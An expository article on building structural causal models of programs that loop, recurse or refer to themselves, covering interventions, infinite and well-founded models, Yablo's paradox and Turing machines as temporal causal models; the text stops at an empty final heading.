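# Causal models of programs that loop, call themselves or refer to themselves

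## Causal models and why programs are hard to fit into them

A structural causal model describes a system mathematically, using a set of variables and one equation for each variable that gives its value in terms of the others. Researchers in economics, epidemiology, philosophy and computer science use these models to work out what would happen if someone changed one part of a system by hand. Halpern (2000), in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, traces the use of these equations to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s and credits the modern framework to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The usual examples are physical or social. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* uses the example of a gas grill, where the knob and the gas connection determine the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. If someone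 sets the flame to low by hand, the meat in the model is rare, whatever the position of the knob.

A short program that runs once from top to bottom fits a causal model perfectly. Each line specifies exactly how to compute one value from others, so nobody has to estimate the equations from noisy data. But most programs repeat steps, and some call themselves or handle their own source code. The modeler has to make some decisions before these programs have a causal model.

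One reason to build causal models of programs is debugging. A programmer with a wrong answer wants to know which intermediate step made the difference, and *Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation* (Gladyshev, Alechina and Logan, 2026) proposes causal models as a way to find out why an error occurred and what could have prevented it. A more theoretical reason is that causal models give meaning to the question "what if this computation had returned something else?" We can answer it by replacing one equation, keeping the rest, and solving. Without a causal model, the question is hard to interpret. If a program adds 2 and 2, a result of 5 is mathematically impossible, so there is no possible situation to examine. The same models also suggest an order among computations based on which depends on which. This order is called logical time and is separate from clock time.

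### A program in three lines

Take this program:

```
a := 2
b := a + 1
c := a * b
```

The sign `:=` is an instruction to compute the right-hand side and store the result under the name on the left. We get a causal model by taking a, b and c as the variables and reading each line as an equation: a = 2, b = a + 1, c = a × b. A solution assigns a value to every variable so that all the equations hold. The only solution here is a = 2, b = 3, c = 6, and these are also the values in memory when the program stops.

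An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves every other equation alone. To find what would have happened if b had been 10, we replace b = a + 1 with b = 10. The equation for a has not changed, so a is still 2, and c is now 2 × 10 = 20. Someone who merely learned that b was 10 in an ordinary run could infer from b = a + 1 that a was 9. The intervention removes that equation, so this inference fails, and the change to b affects only c.

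The equations carry more information than the values do. Changing the third line to `c := b * b - b` leaves the result of the run the same, since 9 − 3 is also 6, and the two versions agree for every starting value of a. But setting b to 10 now makes c equal to 90 rather than 20. So two programs can compute the same function from a to c and still have different causal models, because the effect of changing b depends on how the program computes c.

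Halpern's general definition has the same ingredients. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, and every other variable has a function that determines its value from the values of all the other variables. An intervention alters some of the equations to produce a new model, and a "what if" question is a question about the solutions of that new model.

A model is acyclic if no variable influences itself through others. With finitely many variables, this means that they can be ordered so that each depends only on earlier ones. For the three-line program, the order of the lines works. A model with such an order always has exactly one solution, which can be found by solving the equations in that order. The first variable depends on none of the others, so its equation gives it exactly one value. Each later variable depends only on variables that already have values, so its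 equation also gives it exactly one value.

An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant. A constant depends on nothing, so the variables can still be solved in the same order as before. An acyclic model of this kind therefore has one definite answer to every "what if" question about its variables. In a cyclic model, where influence runs in a circle, this method fails, and there may be no solution, one or several.

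The word "recursive" has nearly opposite meanings in the causal literature and in programming. Halpern treats it as a synonym for "acyclic", and *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) still uses the term "recursive causal models" in that sense. To a programmer, a recursive function is one that calls itself, like a factorial function that computes 4! by first calling itself to compute 3!. A programmer would therefore expect a model with feedback to be called "recursive", but the causal literature calls it "nonrecursive". From here on, "recursive" has only its computing sense, and models without cycles are called acyclic.

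### Loops, self-calls and programs that contain their own code

Wang, Stein and colleagues, in *Typed abstractions for causal probabilistic programming*, call the standard models "inexpressive" and want to ask causal questions about a wider range of programs. It does not take an exotic program to see the problem. A loop is enough:

```
x := 1
repeat three times: x := 2 * x
```

When it runs, x takes the values 1, 2, 4 and 8. Read as an equation, the second line becomes x = 2x, whose only solution is x = 0, a value that x never has during the run. The equally ordinary instruction `x := x + 1` becomes an equation with no solution. The loop reuses one name for several values, while a variable in a causal model has just one value per solution. Icard (2017) writes in *From Programs to Causal Models* that "structural equations do not simulate; they describe." An equation doesn't represent the moment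 at which an instruction changes the contents of memory.

The natural fix is to unroll the model, with a separate copy of the variable for every step: x₀ = 1, x₁ = 2x₀, x₂ = 2x₁, x₃ = 2x₂. The unrolled model is acyclic and has the right solution.

Recursive programs make it harder to know how many copies to write down. Halpern's definition assumes a finite list of variables, fixed in advance. But a factorial function makes a handful of calls for 4 and hundreds for 400, and an intervention that raises the number halfway through creates calls that the original run never made. Ibeling and Icard (2019), in *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, discuss the same difficulty using the example of a radar screen on which an unknown number of aircraft produce identical blips. If someone asks what would have happened had there been five more aircraft, a list of the actual aircraft has no variables for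 those five. Ibeling and Icard therefore allow infinitely many variables from the start. There is a variable for the position of the 77th aircraft whether or not that aircraft exists, and if it doesn't, the value is "undefined". One can treat a program's calls the same way.

The argument for a single solution relied on there being a first variable to solve, and a model with infinitely many variables may not have one. Peters and Halpern (2021), in *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables*, give a counterexample in which every variable is 0 or 1, and X₁ = X₂, X₂ = X₃, X₃ = X₄ and so on forever. No variable depends on itself, even indirectly, but there are two solutions, all zeros and all ones. A function that only calls itself on the next number and returns the result yields exactly these equations, and when run, it never returns anything. Peters and Halpern point out that the solution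 is unique again if the dependence is well-founded, meaning that every chain of dependence, followed backwards, ends after finitely many steps. Ibeling and Icard ensure this by giving every variable a time, a natural number, and letting it depend only on variables with smaller times.

Programs that contain or run their own code are also hard to model. If a program runs itself and uses the result, and the model has a single variable for "what this program returns", that variable appears in its own equation, which makes the model cyclic. Using a separate variable for each run removes the cycle, but if every run starts another, the result is an endless chain much like the one above. A second problem arises even if the program contains a copy of its code but never runs it. The source code is both the instructions that the machine carries out and a string that the program stores or prints. Anyone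 who asks "what if line 3 had been different?" has to decide whether line 3 of the stored copy is different too.

The good behaviour of the three-line program extends quite far, by a theorem of Ibeling and Icard. The theorem covers programs that write each variable at most once, and in which influence always runs from earlier variables to later ones. Every variable must also get a value under every computable intervention, and fixing a variable at the value it would have had anyway must make no difference. Such programs are equivalent to well-ordered, computable systems of equations, in that the two give the same answers to the same "what if" questions. Self-calls and unbounded numbers of variables are therefore no obstacle in themselves. A loop that overwrites x violates the write-once condition unless someone unrolls it. Ibeling and Icard warn that without such restrictions, programs and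 equations handle loops and feedback in incompatible ways.

### Someone has to choose the variables

The variables a, b and c are the obvious ones for the three-line program if one looks at its source code. But an optimising compiler, the software that translates source code into machine code and removes needless work, can do the arithmetic in advance and leave only `c := 6`. The compiled program then has no b to set to 10. One could also leave b out of the model and keep a and c, with the single equation c = a × (a + 1). That model gives the correct result for every change to a, but it cannot be used to answer any question about b.

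Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that many familiar kinds of computation can count as causal models, but only once someone has chosen the variables and defined what counts as an intervention. For a Turing machine, the idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, they suggest treating the cells of the tape as variables and letting an intervention fix the symbol in a cell so that the machine cannot rewrite it. They do not extend this to purely mathematical definitions of functions, which capture what is computable without describing a process. By that standard, a particular program that computes factorials has causal structure, given a choice of variables, but the identity n! = n × (n − 1)! has none of its own.

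One of their examples shows that the choice of variables can determine whether an intervention is a minimal change or a compound one. A circuit has four binary inputs, A₁ to A₄, and is built from gates that output 1 when their two inputs match and 0 otherwise. B₁ compares A₁ with A₂, B₂ compares A₃ with A₄, and the output C compares B₁ with B₂. A second circuit has the same inputs and the same output. Its D₁ does the same job as B₁, but its D₂ computes directly from all four inputs whether the two comparisons agree, and C copies D₂. The settings of each circuit translate exactly into settings of the other, but the interventions do not translate so simply. Setting B₁ to 1 in the first circuit means replacing one equation. Getting the same effect in the second means fixing D₁ at 1 and also rewiring D₂ so that it compares only A₃ with A₄.

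For this reason Peters and Halpern include a set of allowed interventions in the definition of a model, namely those that are "feasible or meaningful", and *Heads or Tails* (2025) does likewise. With programs the choice makes a visible difference. Go back to the loop that doubles x three times, and ask what would have happened if x had been 5:

- Put 5 into x in place of the result of the first doubling, then let the program continue. It ends with x = 20. This is a one-step intervention, the kind that Gladyshev and colleagues use, where one names both a variable and a step.
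- Hold x at 5 for the whole run, so that every attempt to double it fails. It ends with x = 5. This is a held intervention, and it is how Icard defines intervening on a program.

Geiger and colleagues allow a much broader class of interventions, which includes any operation that turns one model into another. Changing a rule therefore counts, such as patching the loop so that it triples x instead of doubling it, which gives 27. None of these kinds of intervention is the only correct one for programs, since each is used for a different question, and the English sentence "what if x had been 5?" fits at least two of them.

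Some choices of variables are better than others. Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 theorem by Sutter and co-workers about neural networks, the systems of simple connected units behind modern AI. According to the theorem, if any mapping is allowed between the states of a network and the variables of an algorithm, then under mild conditions every network that gives the right outputs implements every algorithm for the task that is small enough to fit in it. Geiger and colleagues accept this permissive definition of implementation as a minimum, since even a contrived mapping lets someone control the system in the way the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every such mapping explains much, and they look for ones that also predict what the system will do with new inputs. This is less of a problem for ordinary programs, because the names and lines in their source code are natural candidates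 for variables. But the source code doesn't settle whether a variable should stand for a name, for a name at one step of the run, or for the result of an entire call.

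## A factorial function that calls itself

The factorial of n is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, so 5! is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. A recursive program can compute it in two lines:

```
f(0) = 1
f(n) = n * f(n - 1)    for any other n
```

The first line handles the base case, the one input for which the function returns a value without calling itself. To compute f(5), the computer must multiply 5 by f(4), so it pauses the multiplication and computes f(4) first. The same happens for f(4), f(3), f(2) and f(1), until f(0) returns 1. The multiplications then finish in reverse order and give 1, 2, 6, 24 and 120.

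The researcher John Wentworth draws this kind of run as a causal diagram with one block per call. Every block contains the same small circuit. It takes in a number n, passes n − 1 to the next block, and multiplies n by whatever comes back. Its output is 1 if n is 0 and the product otherwise. If we number the blocks from 0, and write nₖ for the number that goes into block k and rₖ for the result that comes out, the equations are:

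- n₀ = 5, and nₖ₊₁ = nₖ − 1
- rₖ = 1 if nₖ = 0, and rₖ = nₖ × rₖ₊₁ otherwise

The diagram has no cycle, even though the program text mentions f inside the definition of f, because the inner f belongs to the next block. Avoiding a cycle this way requires infinitely many variables, since the equations don't specify a last block. Wentworth calls the repetition a symmetry, and it lets a two-line program describe an infinite diagram.

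### If f(3) were 11

Wentworth asks what f(5) would be if f(3) were 11. Block 2 computes f(3), so we replace the equation for r₂ with r₂ = 11. Then r₁ is 4 × 11 = 44 and r₀ is 5 × 44 = 220, instead of the actual 120. The blocks further down keep their ordinary values but no longer affect f(5).

As with the program that adds 2 and 2, the supposition is only about what a computation returns, and a faulty memory chip could make one call return 11. For Wentworth, a major advantage of the diagrams is that they require no theory of "logical counterfactuals", which are suppositions that some mathematical truth is false.

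We could have changed the input to block 2 instead of its output. If n₂ is 6 rather than 3, block 2 computes 6! = 720, and f(5) returns 5 × 4 × 720 = 14,400. This run takes nine calls instead of six. The diagram already has blocks for the three extra calls, so we don't need to add variables for them.

The answer 220 is specific to this program. Another way to compute factorials is to carry a running product t along:

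```
p(0, t) = t
p(n, t) = p(n - 1, n * t)    for any other n
```

Here p(5, 1) calls p(4, 5), which calls p(3, 20), and so on down to p(0, 120), which returns 120. Each earlier call returns that number unchanged. If p(3, 20) had returned 11, the program would have returned 11.

### An infinite diagram for a program that stops

One commenter objected that if the diagram is infinite, the program never terminates. Wentworth replied that the output doesn't depend on the whole diagram. For an input of 5, block 5 receives 0 and returns 1 whatever the blocks below it contain. Wentworth compared this to lazy evaluation, in which the computer works out a value only when another computation needs it. A lazy evaluator would visit six blocks and stop.

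This reply works for inputs of 0 or more. For an input of −1, the blocks receive −1, −2, −3 and so on, never 0, so the program never returns. Wentworth considers it an advantage that the diagrams can represent such programs too, because a processor stuck in an endless loop is still a physical system that someone can inspect partway through. But an intervention can also stop a program from returning when it otherwise would. If we put −1 into block 2, for example, f(5) never returns.

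### One call or every call

A run of the factorial program calls f(3) at most once, so "f(3)" picks out a single variable. This is not true of every recursive program. In the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, each number is the sum of the previous two:

```
fib(1) = 1
fib(2) = 1
fib(n) = fib(n - 1) + fib(n - 2)    for any larger n
```

To compute fib(5), the program calls fib(4) and fib(3). fib(4) also calls fib(3), so the run contains two separate calls to fib(3), and each returns 2. What would fib(5) be if fib(3) were 10?

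| Calls to fib(3) that return 10 | fib(4) | fib(5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 5 |
| Only the one made by fib(5) | 3 | 13 |
| Only the one made by fib(4) | 11 | 13 |
| Both | 11 | 21 |

Setting either call to fib(3) alone gives the same result only because the function adds its recursive calls with equal weight. If we change the last line to `fib(n) = 2 * fib(n - 1) + fib(n - 2)`, fib(5) is normally 17. Setting the fib(3) call made by fib(5) to 10 gives 24, setting the one made by fib(4) gives 45, and setting both gives 52. So Wentworth's questions are unambiguous once someone has named a block of the diagram, but a function's name and input may not be enough to identify one.

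The number of candidates grows quickly. Source Academy's edition of Abelson and Sussman's programming textbook uses this function as an example of waste, because the program computes all of fib(3) twice to get fib(5), and the number of steps grows exponentially with the input. Running fib(30) makes 317,811 separate calls to fib(3).

The usual way to avoid the repeated work is to store each result the first time it is computed and look it up afterwards. A model of the improved program has a single variable for fib(3), which feeds both additions, so setting it to 10 gives 21. The two programs return the same number for every input, but getting 13 requires setting the variable for just one call to fib(3), and that variable exists only in the model of the first program. The textbook mentions a proposal for a smart compiler that would make such improvements automatically. The separate calls would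 then disappear from the running program, as b did from the three-line one.

Outside programming, it is harder to say whether two copies of a computation should count as one variable or two. In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant told the interviewer, Daniel Filan, that Pearl's framework doesn't work well for variables that are copies or simplified versions of one another. Such variables arise whenever one agent simulates another. Garrabrant thinks a variable is nothing more than the information it carries, so if X and X′ are copies, it makes no sense to ask which of them Y depends on.

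For the Fibonacci program this seems too strong. The two calls to fib(3) carry the same information in every ordinary run, but the call tree shows which addition uses each call. In the weighted version, setting one call gives 24 and setting the other gives 45. Garrabrant's claim is more plausible for the part of Pearl's work he mainly discusses, which infers causal structure from statistical data. Two quantities that always agree are indistinguishable in such data, and outside programming there is often no source code to consult. The standard diagrams also have no way to mark two variables as copies. A modeller who already knows about the copies can get around this by adding one shared variable for the value of fib(3), from which both calls take their results. In the unweighted version, setting the shared variable gives 21, while setting only one call gives 13.

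### Without the base case

Suppose we delete the line f(0) = 1 and let f(n) = n × f(n − 1) hold for every integer n. The equation for f(0) is now f(0) = 0 × f(−1), which is 0 whatever f(−1) is. So f(1) = 1 × 0 = 0, f(2) = 2 × 0 = 0, and continuing this way, f(5) must also be 0.

The program, however, never returns, even though the equations have a definite answer. The call f(0) has to wait for f(−1) before it can multiply, f(−1) waits for f(−2), and so on. (If multiplication were lazy and stopped as soon as it met a 0, the program would return 0.) We can describe the run inside the model by allowing "undefined" as a value, as Ibeling and Icard do for aircraft that don't exist. If anything times "undefined" is "undefined", then "undefined" everywhere is also a solution, and it is the one that matches the run.

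Other equations don't determine a single answer. One example is g(n) = g(n + 1), the numerical version of the chain of zeros and ones from Peters and Halpern. Every constant function solves it, so g(0) can be any number. If we intervene to set g(3) to 10, then g(0), g(1) and g(2) must also be 10, but g(4) and all later values can still be any number, as long as they are all equal.

Peters and Halpern also give a chain in which each variable comes from the next by the rule of the Collatz problem, which halves an even number and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. Here too, X₁ can be any positive whole number, because we can let X₂ be twice X₁, X₃ twice X₂, and so on. Every variable after X₁ is then even, so the rule halves it to give the one before.

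### Yablo's paradox

An infinite system can also have no solution at all, even though no variable influences itself. The best-known example comes from the philosophy of truth, where the standard paradox is the liar sentence, "this sentence is false". Many philosophers thought that such paradoxes needed some kind of circularity. The philosopher Stephen Yablo, in *Paradox without Self-Reference*, answered with an endless list of sentences:

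- S₁: for all k > 1, Sₖ is untrue
- S₂: for all k > 2, Sₖ is untrue
- S₃: for all k > 3, Sₖ is untrue, and so on.

The system of equations sets Sₙ to 1 if every later variable is 0, and to 0 otherwise. Each variable depends only on later ones, so the dependencies form no cycle.

To prove that no assignment works, suppose some Sₙ is 1. Then all the later variables are 0, including Sₙ₊₁. But everything after Sₙ₊₁ is also 0, so the equation for Sₙ₊₁ makes it 1, which is a contradiction. So every Sₙ must be 0. But then everything after S₁ is 0, so the equation for S₁ makes it 1, which is also a contradiction.

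No finite number of interventions can repair this. If we set S₅ to 1, then S₁ to S₄ are all 0 without contradiction, but the sentences from S₆ onwards form another copy of the same list. If we write the list as a program whose function checks the later sentences one at a time, the paradox becomes ordinary infinite recursion. No call ever returns, because the call for S₁ starts the call for S₂, which starts the call for S₃, and so on.

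Schlechta (2025), in *Further Comments on Yablo's Construction*, points out that any finite piece of the list is free of paradox. If the list stops at S₁₀₀, no true sentence comes after S₁₀₀, so S₁₀₀ is 1 and the other 99 are 0. With a thousand sentences, only S₁₀₀₀ is 1. The infinite list has no last sentence to be 1. Studying an infinite model by cutting it off at some large number can therefore mislead, since every cut-off version of this list has exactly one solution and the full version has none.

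Yablo's list has no solution, while the chain g(n) = g(n + 1) has too many. The important difference is that each of Yablo's sentences depends on infinitely many others. *Structural Fixed-Point Theorems* (Rabern and Rabern, 2021) proves that a system without circles always has at least one solution if every variable has two possible values and depends on only finitely many others. For every k, we can solve the first k equations by giving arbitrary values to the variables beyond them. Infinitely many of these partial solutions agree on the first variable, infinitely many of those agree on the second, and so on. The values we collect in this way satisfy every equation, because each equation involves only finitely many variables, and some partial solution satisfies it and agrees with our collected values on all of them. This last step fails for Yablo's list because the 1 moves further and further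 out in the partial solutions, so the collected values are all 0, which is not a solution.

The theorem also needs the limit on the number of values. Suppose c(n) = c(n + 1) + 1 and the values have to be whole numbers of at least 0. Each variable depends on just one other, but there is no solution, because c(0) would have to be at least n for every n.

Schlechta (2023), in *Comments on Yablo's Construction*, shows that a two-valued system can be paradoxical in this way only if it has both endless chains of dependence and variables with infinitely many inputs. *Reference Digraphs of Non-Self-Referential Paradoxes* cites a stronger theorem by Rabern and colleagues, that infinitely many of the variables must have infinitely many inputs. Schlechta's 2025 paper argues that, under some restrictions on the formulas, every paradox without circles contains the graph of Yablo's list.

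Some philosophers think the list is circular. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Yablo Paradox*, Graham Priest objected in 1997 that the sentences come from one predicate, roughly "no number greater than x satisfies this predicate", which refers to itself. *The Yablo Paradox* accepts this but doubts that it explains much, because every predicate in arithmetic refers to itself in the same technical sense, and most are harmless. It also describes a version that avoids such predicates by writing out each sentence as an infinite conjunction.

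The dispute matters less for causal models than it might seem, because a causal model describes variables, and neither the list nor the factorial program has a circle among its variables. The circle Priest found is in the finite description that generates the list. The factorial program's text is also circular, since it defines f in terms of f.

Unrolling a circular system into an infinite one can also change the number of solutions. The liar sentence corresponds to L = 1 − L, which has no solution if L must be 0 or 1. If we give every step its own copy, so that L₁ = 1 − L₂, L₂ = 1 − L₃ and so on, the system has two solutions: 0, 1, 0, 1, … and 1, 0, 1, 0, …. The encyclopedia describes a more careful method, called unwinding, which turns the liar into Yablo's list and so preserves the paradox.

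### What guarantees an answer

The absence of circles guarantees exactly one solution when there are finitely many variables. This guarantee fails with infinitely many variables, as g and Yablo's list show, so we should instead require dependence to be well-founded.

The argument is similar to the one for finite models. Suppose a well-founded system had two solutions that differed on some variable. The variable has the same equation in both, so the solutions must also differ on one of its inputs, on one of that input's inputs, and so on without end. Well-foundedness rules out such a chain. A solution also exists, because we can start with the variables that have no inputs and work upwards. If we could never reach some variable, we could never reach one of its inputs either, and this would give another endless chain. An intervention only removes dependences, so the system stays well-founded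 and every "what if" question has exactly one answer.

The original factorial equations pass this test if we use one variable for each f(n) with n at least 0. There are infinitely many variables, but every chain of dependence ends at f(0). We can also remove the paradox from Yablo's list by reversing it, so that each sentence is about all the earlier ones. S₁ then has nothing before it and is true, and every other sentence is false.

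In Wentworth's diagram, each block's result depends on the next block's, without end. For an input of 5, however, the chain ends at block 5, where the result is 1 whatever the next block returns. So whether the dependence is well-founded varies with the input, and an intervention that puts −1 into a block can make it no longer well-founded.

Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, add a second condition, that each variable has only finitely many direct inputs. Together the two conditions mean that the variables can be put in an order where each has only finitely many before it. Programs need the second condition, although the uniqueness argument doesn't. For example, a variable that is 1 exactly when all of X₁, X₂, X₃, … are 1 may have a definite value, but a program that checked them one by one would never finish confirming that it was 1.

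Halpern and Peters (2021), in *Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables*, don't require acyclic models to be well-founded. They require only that the variables have some order in which changing a later one never affects the earlier ones. They want to include systems that change in continuous time, where there is another moment between any two, and one can go back through ever earlier moments without reaching a first. They accept that their acyclic models may have several solutions. A program runs in separate steps from a first step onwards, so this freedom is less necessary for modelling it.

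A system can have a single solution without being well-founded. In the factorial equations with no base case, for example, dependence runs back forever, but f(5) still has to be 0. This is only because the equation for f(0) multiplies by 0. If the equations were f(n) = n + f(n − 1) instead, f(5) could be any number.

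## A loop unrolled step by step, up to a full Turing machine

A loop can compute factorials without any self-calls. This one multiplies a running total t by 1, then 2, then 3 and so on:

```
k := 0
t := 1
repeat five times:
    k := k + 1
    t := k * t
```

It ends with k = 5 and t = 120. To unroll it, we write each pass's copies of k and t in terms of the copies from the pass before:

- k₀ = 0, and kᵢ₊₁ = kᵢ + 1
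- t₀ = 1, and tᵢ₊₁ = (kᵢ + 1) × tᵢ

The equation for t contains kᵢ + 1 instead of kᵢ₊₁ because a copy may only use values from the previous pass. Every chain of dependence ends at pass 0, so the model is well-founded and every "what if" question has exactly one answer. This would still be true if the loop repeated forever.

However, the answer can depend on how much of the run we count as one step. If we set k to 10 in the third pass of the model above, then k₃ = 10. Since t₃ depends on k₂, it is still 6, and then t₄ = 11 × 6 = 66 and t₅ = 12 × 66 = 792. If we instead count each line as a step, we can set k to 10 between the first and second lines of the third pass. Then t is 10 × 2 = 20 after that pass, 220 after the next one and 2,640 at the end. The line-by-line model can represent both interventions, since setting k to 10 after the second line gives 792 again, but it needs an extra variable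 for which line comes next.

### Circles that become delays

Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models*, build a one-step delay into the definition of a causal model. ("Non-recursive" in their title means "cyclic".) Each variable has one equation, which gives its next value in terms of the current values, so influence takes one step to travel along each arrow in the diagram. The diagram can contain cycles because a variable on a cycle can influence itself only at later steps.

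Their example is a medicine that works only if the patient takes it on two consecutive days. T is 1 on the days when the patient takes it. R is 0 for ill, ½ for halfway there and 1 for recovered, and its next value is:

- 1 if R is already 1, or if R is ½ and T is 1
- ½ if R is 0 and T is 1
- 0 otherwise

Suppose the patient takes the medicine at steps 2, 4 and 5. Then R is ½ at step 3, 0 at step 4, ½ at step 5, and 1 from step 6 onwards. If we intervene to add a dose at step 3, R reaches 1 at step 4.

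Without the delay, the same rule would be an equation with R on both sides. For T = 1 its only solution is R = 1, so a single dose would always cure the patient. For T = 0 it has two solutions, R = 0 and R = 1, and the halfway value would not occur in either case.

The modeller must decide how long a step is so that the delay has a definite meaning. Gladyshev and colleagues give the example of a deadline model that can count in minutes or seconds. Both versions describe the same process, but an intervention at step 5 in the minutes version corresponds to one at step 300 in the seconds version. Some influences take longer than one step. Gladyshev and colleagues prove that adding variables to store old values and pass them along can always handle these influences, and that the model's size grows at most quadratically.

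A model with finitely many variables, each with finitely many possible values, has finitely many overall states. A run must therefore eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats, as long as any outside inputs repeat too. Running the model until it starts to repeat therefore shows whether the patient ever recovers. Gladyshev and colleagues prove that checking such statements takes polynomial time in the size of the model. This result has limited use for programs, because their measure of size includes a full table for every equation, with a row for each combination of values. With ten variables of ten values each, every table has ten billion rows.

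### A Turing machine as a causal model

Some programs need unlimited memory, which a finite model can't provide. The usual idealisation of such programs is a Turing machine, which has an endless tape of cells, a head over one of them, and a finite set of internal states. At each step, the state and the symbol under the head determine which symbol to write, which way to move, and which state comes next. In *Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation*, Gladyshev and colleagues construct a causal model for every Turing machine.

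The model has a variable S for the state and a variable Xᵢ for every whole number i, positive or negative. X₀ is the symbol under the head, X₁ is the symbol one cell to the right, X₋₁ is the symbol one cell to the left, and so on. The numbering travels with the head, which gives these equations:

- The next value of S comes from the machine's table, given S and X₀.
- If the head moves right, every Xᵢ takes the value of Xᵢ₊₁, except that X₋₁ takes the symbol the machine has just written.
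- If the head moves left, every Xᵢ takes the value of Xᵢ₋₁, except that X₁ takes the symbol the machine has just written.
- If S is a final state, every variable keeps its value.

Take a machine that replaces each 1 with a 0 and moves right, until it reads a blank cell, moves right once more and stops. If it starts on the first of three 1s, the run looks like this, with "_" for a blank:

| Step | S | X₋₃ | X₋₂ | X₋₁ | X₀ | X₁ | X₂ |
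|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | go | _ | _ | _ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | go | _ | _ | 0 | 1 | 1 | _ |
| 2 | go | _ | 0 | 0 | 1 | _ | _ |
| 3 | go | 0 | 0 | 0 | _ | _ | _ |
| 4 | stop | 0 | 0 | _ | _ | _ | _ |

The tape seems to slide left under a head that stays still. By step 4 the first 0 has moved to X₋₄, just outside the table.

With this numbering, S depends on two variables and each Xᵢ on at most five. If the cells had permanent numbers and the state had its own variable, the next state would depend on whichever cell the head was over, and so potentially on every cell of an endless tape.

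An intervention on X₁ can affect different tape cells at different steps, because X₁ stands for the cell to the right of the head and the head moves. Making X₁ blank at step 0 erases the second 1, so the machine stops early with 0 _ 1 on the tape. Making it blank at step 1 erases the third 1, and the tape ends as 0 0 _. If we hold X₁ at 1 for the whole run, every move to the right brings the head to another 1, so the machine never stops.

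Holding one physical cell fixed, as Geiger and colleagues suggest for Turing machines, is a different intervention. If we hold the second cell at 1, the machine fails to erase it but still stops, with 0 1 0. In the model with moving numbers, the same intervention means setting X₁ at step 0, X₀ at step 1, X₋₁ at step 2 and so on. We can write that list only if we know where the head will be at each step, and an earlier intervention may have changed its path.

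The main theorem is that a machine accepts an input exactly when its causal model, started with the same input, reaches an accepting state. To prove it, Gladyshev and colleagues translate each snapshot of the machine into values for the model's variables, then check that one step of the model gives the values for the machine's next snapshot. They need only three cases: the head moves left, the head moves right, or the machine has halted.

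They prove similar theorems for two other types of machine. A linear bounded automaton is a Turing machine that can't leave the stretch of tape containing its input. A finite model is enough for it. The model needs about twice as many variables as that stretch has cells, because the contents can slide in either direction. A nondeterministic machine may have several permitted moves at each step, so the equations return sets of possible values and the run becomes a branching tree. In that model, one variable has to hold the state, the written symbol and the direction. If they were in separate variables, the state from one permitted move could be combined with the direction from another.

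All these theorems are about runs without interventions, so they give no reason to prefer one encoding over another. The paper's appendix gives a second model for linear bounded automata, with a single variable whose values are complete snapshots of the machine. This model reproduces every run just as faithfully, but Gladyshev and colleagues point out that you can't use it to intervene on only the symbol the head is reading.

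### Causes at named steps

The models also define what counts as a cause. A value at one step is a cause of a value at another step if both occur in the actual run and some other choice of the first value would have prevented the second. In a nondeterministic model, that other choice must prevent the second value on every branch. If a cause consists of several values, no smaller set of them can meet these conditions. For example, if a machine accepts strings in which 0s and 1s alternate, it accepts the input 0101. Changing the second symbol to 0 makes the machine reject, so that symbol is a cause of the acceptance.

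A computer can always answer a causal question that names the steps. To find out whether the symbol under the head at step 3 is a cause of the state at step 50, we run the machine for 50 steps, then run it again with each of the other symbols at step 3. There are finitely many symbols to try.

This method fails if we replace "the state at step 50" with "the machine eventually halts". A run that hasn't halted after a million steps may still halt later, so we never know when to stop waiting. No other method works for all machines either, because it would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do. If the tape is bounded, we can always find out whether the machine halts, because the run must either halt or return to an earlier configuration and repeat forever.

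However, naming an exact step makes a delay that hardly matters count the same as an endless loop. If a machine halts at step 50 and an intervention delays it until step 51, then under the definition, the intervention prevents "halted at step 50". We can reduce the problem by asking about a much later step, such as step 1,000. Every variable keeps its value after halting, so "the state at step 1,000 is final" means that the machine halted by then, and the question is still decidable.

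### Flipped bits and software patches

One-step interventions are a natural way to represent soft errors, in which a cosmic ray or radioactive decay flips a bit in memory without damaging the hardware. The program then runs the same instructions on the wrong data. Gladyshev and colleagues propose testing how well a system tolerates such errors by changing values at various steps and following the consequences. They mention the 2025 recall of 6,000 Airbus aircraft, which followed claims that intense solar radiation had corrupted data needed by the flight controls.

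A "one-step" interference lasts for one step, but its effects can last much longer. In the factorial loop, a single wrong value of k changes every later value of t. In other programs, the next instruction overwrites the error.

A software patch, by contrast, changes an instruction. Gladyshev and colleagues use a one-variable model to show that a finite list of one-step interventions can't always reproduce the effect of such a change. The variable X is 0 or 1, and its equation always gives 1 as the next value, so X is 1 from step 1 onwards, whatever its starting value. If the equation is changed to always give 0, X is 0 from step 1 onwards. One-step interventions can set X to 0 at any finite number of steps, but at the step after the last intervention, the unchanged equation makes X equal to 1 again.

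A held intervention would work in this example, since holding X at 0 forever gives the same run as the new rule. It wouldn't work for a rule whose output varies. If we patch the loop that doubles x three times so that it triples x instead, then starting from 1 it gives 3, 9, 27. Holding x at a single value can't produce that sequence. A list of three one-step interventions can, but only for that starting value. Starting from 2, the patched loop gives 6, 18, 54, so we would need a new list, whereas the same patch works for all inputs.

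Gladyshev and colleagues define rule changes finely enough to alter a single row of an equation's table from a chosen step onwards. The equation then gives a new output for one combination of inputs and behaves as before for all others. They leave the logic of such changes to future work.

The distinction between a flipped bit and a patch also depends on the choice of variables. Ordinary computers store their instructions in the same kind of memory as their data. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in a stored instruction, the flip is a one-step intervention in a model whose variables are memory cells, but a rule change in a model whose equations are the program's instructions.

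### After the program stops

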